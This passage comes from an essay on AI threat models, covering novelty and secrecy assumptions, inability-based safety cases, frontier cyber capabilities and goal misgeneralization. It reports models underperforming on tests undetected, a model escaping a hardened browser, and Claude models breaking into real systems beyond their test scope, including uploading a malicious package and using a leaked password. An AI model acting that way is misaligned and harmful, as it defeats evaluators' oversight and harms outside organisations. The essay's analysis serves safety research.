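| Attackers need past attacks to train a model on | Task examples | General knowledge in the weights, feedback |
| An unusual or secret system is safe | Knowledge of that system | Feedback, leaked documents in the prompt |
| No AI could carry out an unprecedented plan | Examples of the whole plan | Knowledge of the separate steps, feedback on each |
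| A model that fails today's tests is safe | The ability itself | Better prompts, tools, more time |

### Past attacks as training data

The NCSC's 2024 forecast assumed that a model could write malware that evades security filters only if it had been trained on good exploit data. On the Zero Energy range, however, general knowledge and feedback were enough.

Relying on novelty for protection is more reasonable where feedback is slow and expensive. A hacker learns within seconds whether a stolen password works, but a biologist may need weeks and a laboratory to learn what a mutation does. Protein models trained without viral proteins did worse on viruses, and making the models larger didn't close the gap. Scarce data is therefore better protection in biology than in computing, although a language model trained on filtered data can get some of the missing facts from text in its prompt.

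Examples are still useful to hackers. Goemans and colleagues warn that a state could fine-tune a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities, making the model more capable than its testers realised. Threat modellers should count such a collection as an advantage, but shouldn't assume that attackers without one are harmless.

### Secret and unusual systems

A company that runs control software written in-house might think it is safe from AI because no model has seen similar software. Goldfarb and Lindsay made a military version of this argument in 2020. They expected clever enemies to defeat AI by going "beyond the training set".

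Cryptographers rejected a similar idea in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should need to stay secret. Many people have to know how a cipher system works, so the enemy will probably find out eventually, and replacing a whole system is much harder than changing a key.

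Kerckhoffs worried about spies and captured equipment. AI adds another reason not to rely on a secret design, because a model may be able to work it out by experiment. A good key doesn't have this weakness. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. An unusual network reveals much more, so an attacker can work it out one piece at a time. An error message may reveal which software a machine runs, and the settings on one machine may contain the address of the next.

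Secrecy still has some value under Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker who has to explore makes more mistakes, which gives defenders more chances to notice, and one with thousands of other targets may move on. But this protection shrinks as exploring gets easier. Home-made software also has a drawback, since few people outside the company have looked for its flaws.

### Whether language models originate ideas

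The assumption that AI couldn't carry out an unprecedented plan, such as taking control from people, usually rests on the broader claim that language models only recombine what people have written, so they couldn't devise a plan that nobody has written down. The technology writer Jon Udell, quoted by Willison (2024), thought there were very few genuinely new ideas and methods and added, "I don't expect LLMs to produce them". In April 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made a single discovery. Two months later, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) asked whether the models were intelligent or were "just drawing on a repository of existing knowledge".

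Some forum writers argued that an occasional insight proves little, because even a generator of random words would eventually produce one. They thought a model would have to produce and recognise insights at least as often as human scientists do. Others suspected that the models' design lacked something, because a model's weights stay fixed after training and it has nothing like the idle thinking in which people make unexpected connections.

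The strongest reply comes from the results of 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists three problems from well-known collections that AI helped solve that year. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The other two problems come from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one, and OpenAI's Astra answered half of the other.

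The complaint about frequency is also harder to sustain now, at least in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. But people still choose the problems, train the models and check the answers, so results from a simple prompt can depend on a good deal of human expertise.

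All of this may still be recombination, but Udell also wrote that most creative acts are new combinations of known ideas. Whether a plan is a recombination or something wholly new makes little difference to a threat model. A plan to take control of a government might combine persuasion, fraud, hacking and bribery, all of which a model's training text describes at length in histories, court records and novels. The combination could be unprecedented even if every step was familiar, much like the composite tasks that Tong and colleagues analysed.

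A better defence of the assumption is that such a plan would get little useful feedback. Unlike a proof, which a mathematician or a computer can check, a seizure of power can't be rehearsed against the real opponents, who will react, and one failed step may end the attempt. Models have done much worse on tasks where checks are slow, such as Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method. Small error rates also compound over a long plan, as on a 32-step cyber range.

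The protection comes from models being unreliable at long plans with few second chances, and it weakens as they become more reliable. Researchers can track that reliability, but they can't tell from the absence of a precedent how close the first successful attempt is.

### Arguments from inability

Developers have often assumed that a model is safe if it fails tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledged that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. It also warned that this would soon change and that the company would need reliable safeguards.

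This reasoning has a formal version in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for AI. The simplest is total inability, meaning that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.

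Goemans and colleagues, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for making this argument about cyber attacks. AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary for general readers, suggested that it could work for some of the systems of 2024. A developer would go through five steps:

1. List the ways in which the model could help an attacker, and examine at least the easiest ones. If the model can't help with those, the harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.
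2. Choose proxy tasks for each, such as hacking puzzles that resemble the steps of a real attack.
3. Find out how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks without the model, and use that to set a limit. For example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Test the model as thoroughly as the threat requires, if necessary with the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning.
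5. Write down "defeaters", the ways in which the argument could turn out to be wrong.

Experts can list conventional kinds of attack and test for them, but they can't write a test for a kind nobody has thought of. The template therefore offers almost no evidence that a model is incapable of novel attacks. Instead, the developer watches for them after release and prepares to revise the safety case or take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues pointed out that the harm could come faster than the response, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may not catch misuse of an open model in time. They also noted that no language model had yet led to a novel attack.

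Models that fail at easy tasks don't always fail at hard ones, which weakens the case for starting with the easiest attacks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

A model can also fail a test because the testers withheld something a determined user would supply. For example, Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the software handled the model's memory. A model might also fail on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI told it to.

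Testing an attack only a few times can also miss a real risk. If a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 trials will all fail. An attacker who tries it on 500 similar targets is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Still, failure can be good evidence when capable testers have tried hard to get a model to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's failure on all of Irregular's elite challenges suggests that some targets were beyond it in September 2026. Such evidence applies only to the model and tools tested, and only for a limited time. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting limits cautiously enough that a moderate improvement after the test doesn't make the model dangerous.

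### Known and novel threats in developers' rules

OpenAI's framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability largely by novelty. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without people |
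| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets |

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Being stricter about novel threats makes sense because defenders have had no chance to prepare for them. But the two levels give early warning only if models reach High well before Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. That left about seven months to prepare.

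Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have been trained on those flaws, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this version, and while being tested it also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

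These flaws are new, but the published results don't show whether Astra used new strategies to find and exploit them. Under the framework, either new flaws or new strategies are enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI released the model two days later, having concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. Its case for the model's safety in this area no longer depends on the model lacking the capability.

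AI companies keep changing these rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. In May, Anthropic had revised its own policy's threshold for help with producing novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat more closely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic promises to keep certain protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. These include access controls and programs that screen for dangerous requests.

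### When ability carries over and restraint does not

A model that can act effectively in an unfamiliar situation may still not behave as its developers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail outside its training conditions. In capability misgeneralization, it becomes incompetent, while in goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

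The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level in a simple video game. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

| What the agent has learned | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
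|---|---|---|
| To collect the coin | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| To run to the end | Succeeds | Fails, skilfully |
| Too little to avoid obstacles | Fails | Fails |

The training levels couldn't separate the two goals because both led to the same score. In Bayesian terms, each level multiplied the odds between them by one, so a million more levels of the same kind would have left the odds unchanged. But clumsiness lowered the score on every level, so training corrected it.

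This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was on every training level of the coin game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any kind of learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that researchers can't yet show conclusively that a system in these examples has learned a wrong goal, and that such failures often look like failures of ability. Researchers have to infer an agent's goal from its behavior.

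Feedback makes the problem worse for agents in unfamiliar environments. An agent can become more effective by trying actions and seeing which ones work, but it doesn't learn from this which actions are allowed. That information has to come from training or the prompt.

### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were supposed to find a secret piece of information on a practice target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and the prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had described the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures,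 in which the models had believed the real targets were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic concluded that this explanation was too generous.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

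Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only 1 in 100 of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

The researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Stating that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, compared with 40% when it was three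 turns old. Evidently, an instruction in the prompt can become much less effective after the model has taken a few more steps.

An unreleased research model behaved somewhat better. It ran tests to check whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed copy. After breaking into another organisation's system, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. When the researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always ended it soon after its original target went offline.

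A model can hold on to a mistaken belief that it is in a simulation by supposing that the simulation contains a sealed copy of the internet. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of the real internet is twice as likely if the internet is real. Ten signs make the odds about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 against one. But a perfect copy would produce all the same signs, so they can't count against it. The model's error was to give a perfect copy so much weight initially, when building one would be practically impossible.

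Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it accessed the company's system from 69% to 23%, and in those 23% it mostly just read pages. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up on an impossible task, but the command for giving up didn't work, and it then attacked an outside system.

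Anthropic doesn't call any of this goal misgeneralization, and the term fits only partly. Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5, but suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one when unsure. During training, Mythos 5 occasionally excused reckless acts by saying, correctly, that a website was fake. In such an environment, a model whose goal is to avoid real harm and one whose goal is only to finish the task can act the same way, like the two agents in the coin game. The reruns suggest that Mythos 5 gave too little weight to harm that was likely but not certain. But it mostly held back when it was certain of the harm, and an agent whose only goal was the task would not have.

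The company also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and doesn't regard this as a new kind of misalignment. It now thinks it made a mistake by training Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises showed less biased reasoning.

In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The repeats therefore can't show how often either model would mistake the real internet for a simulation and cause such harm there.
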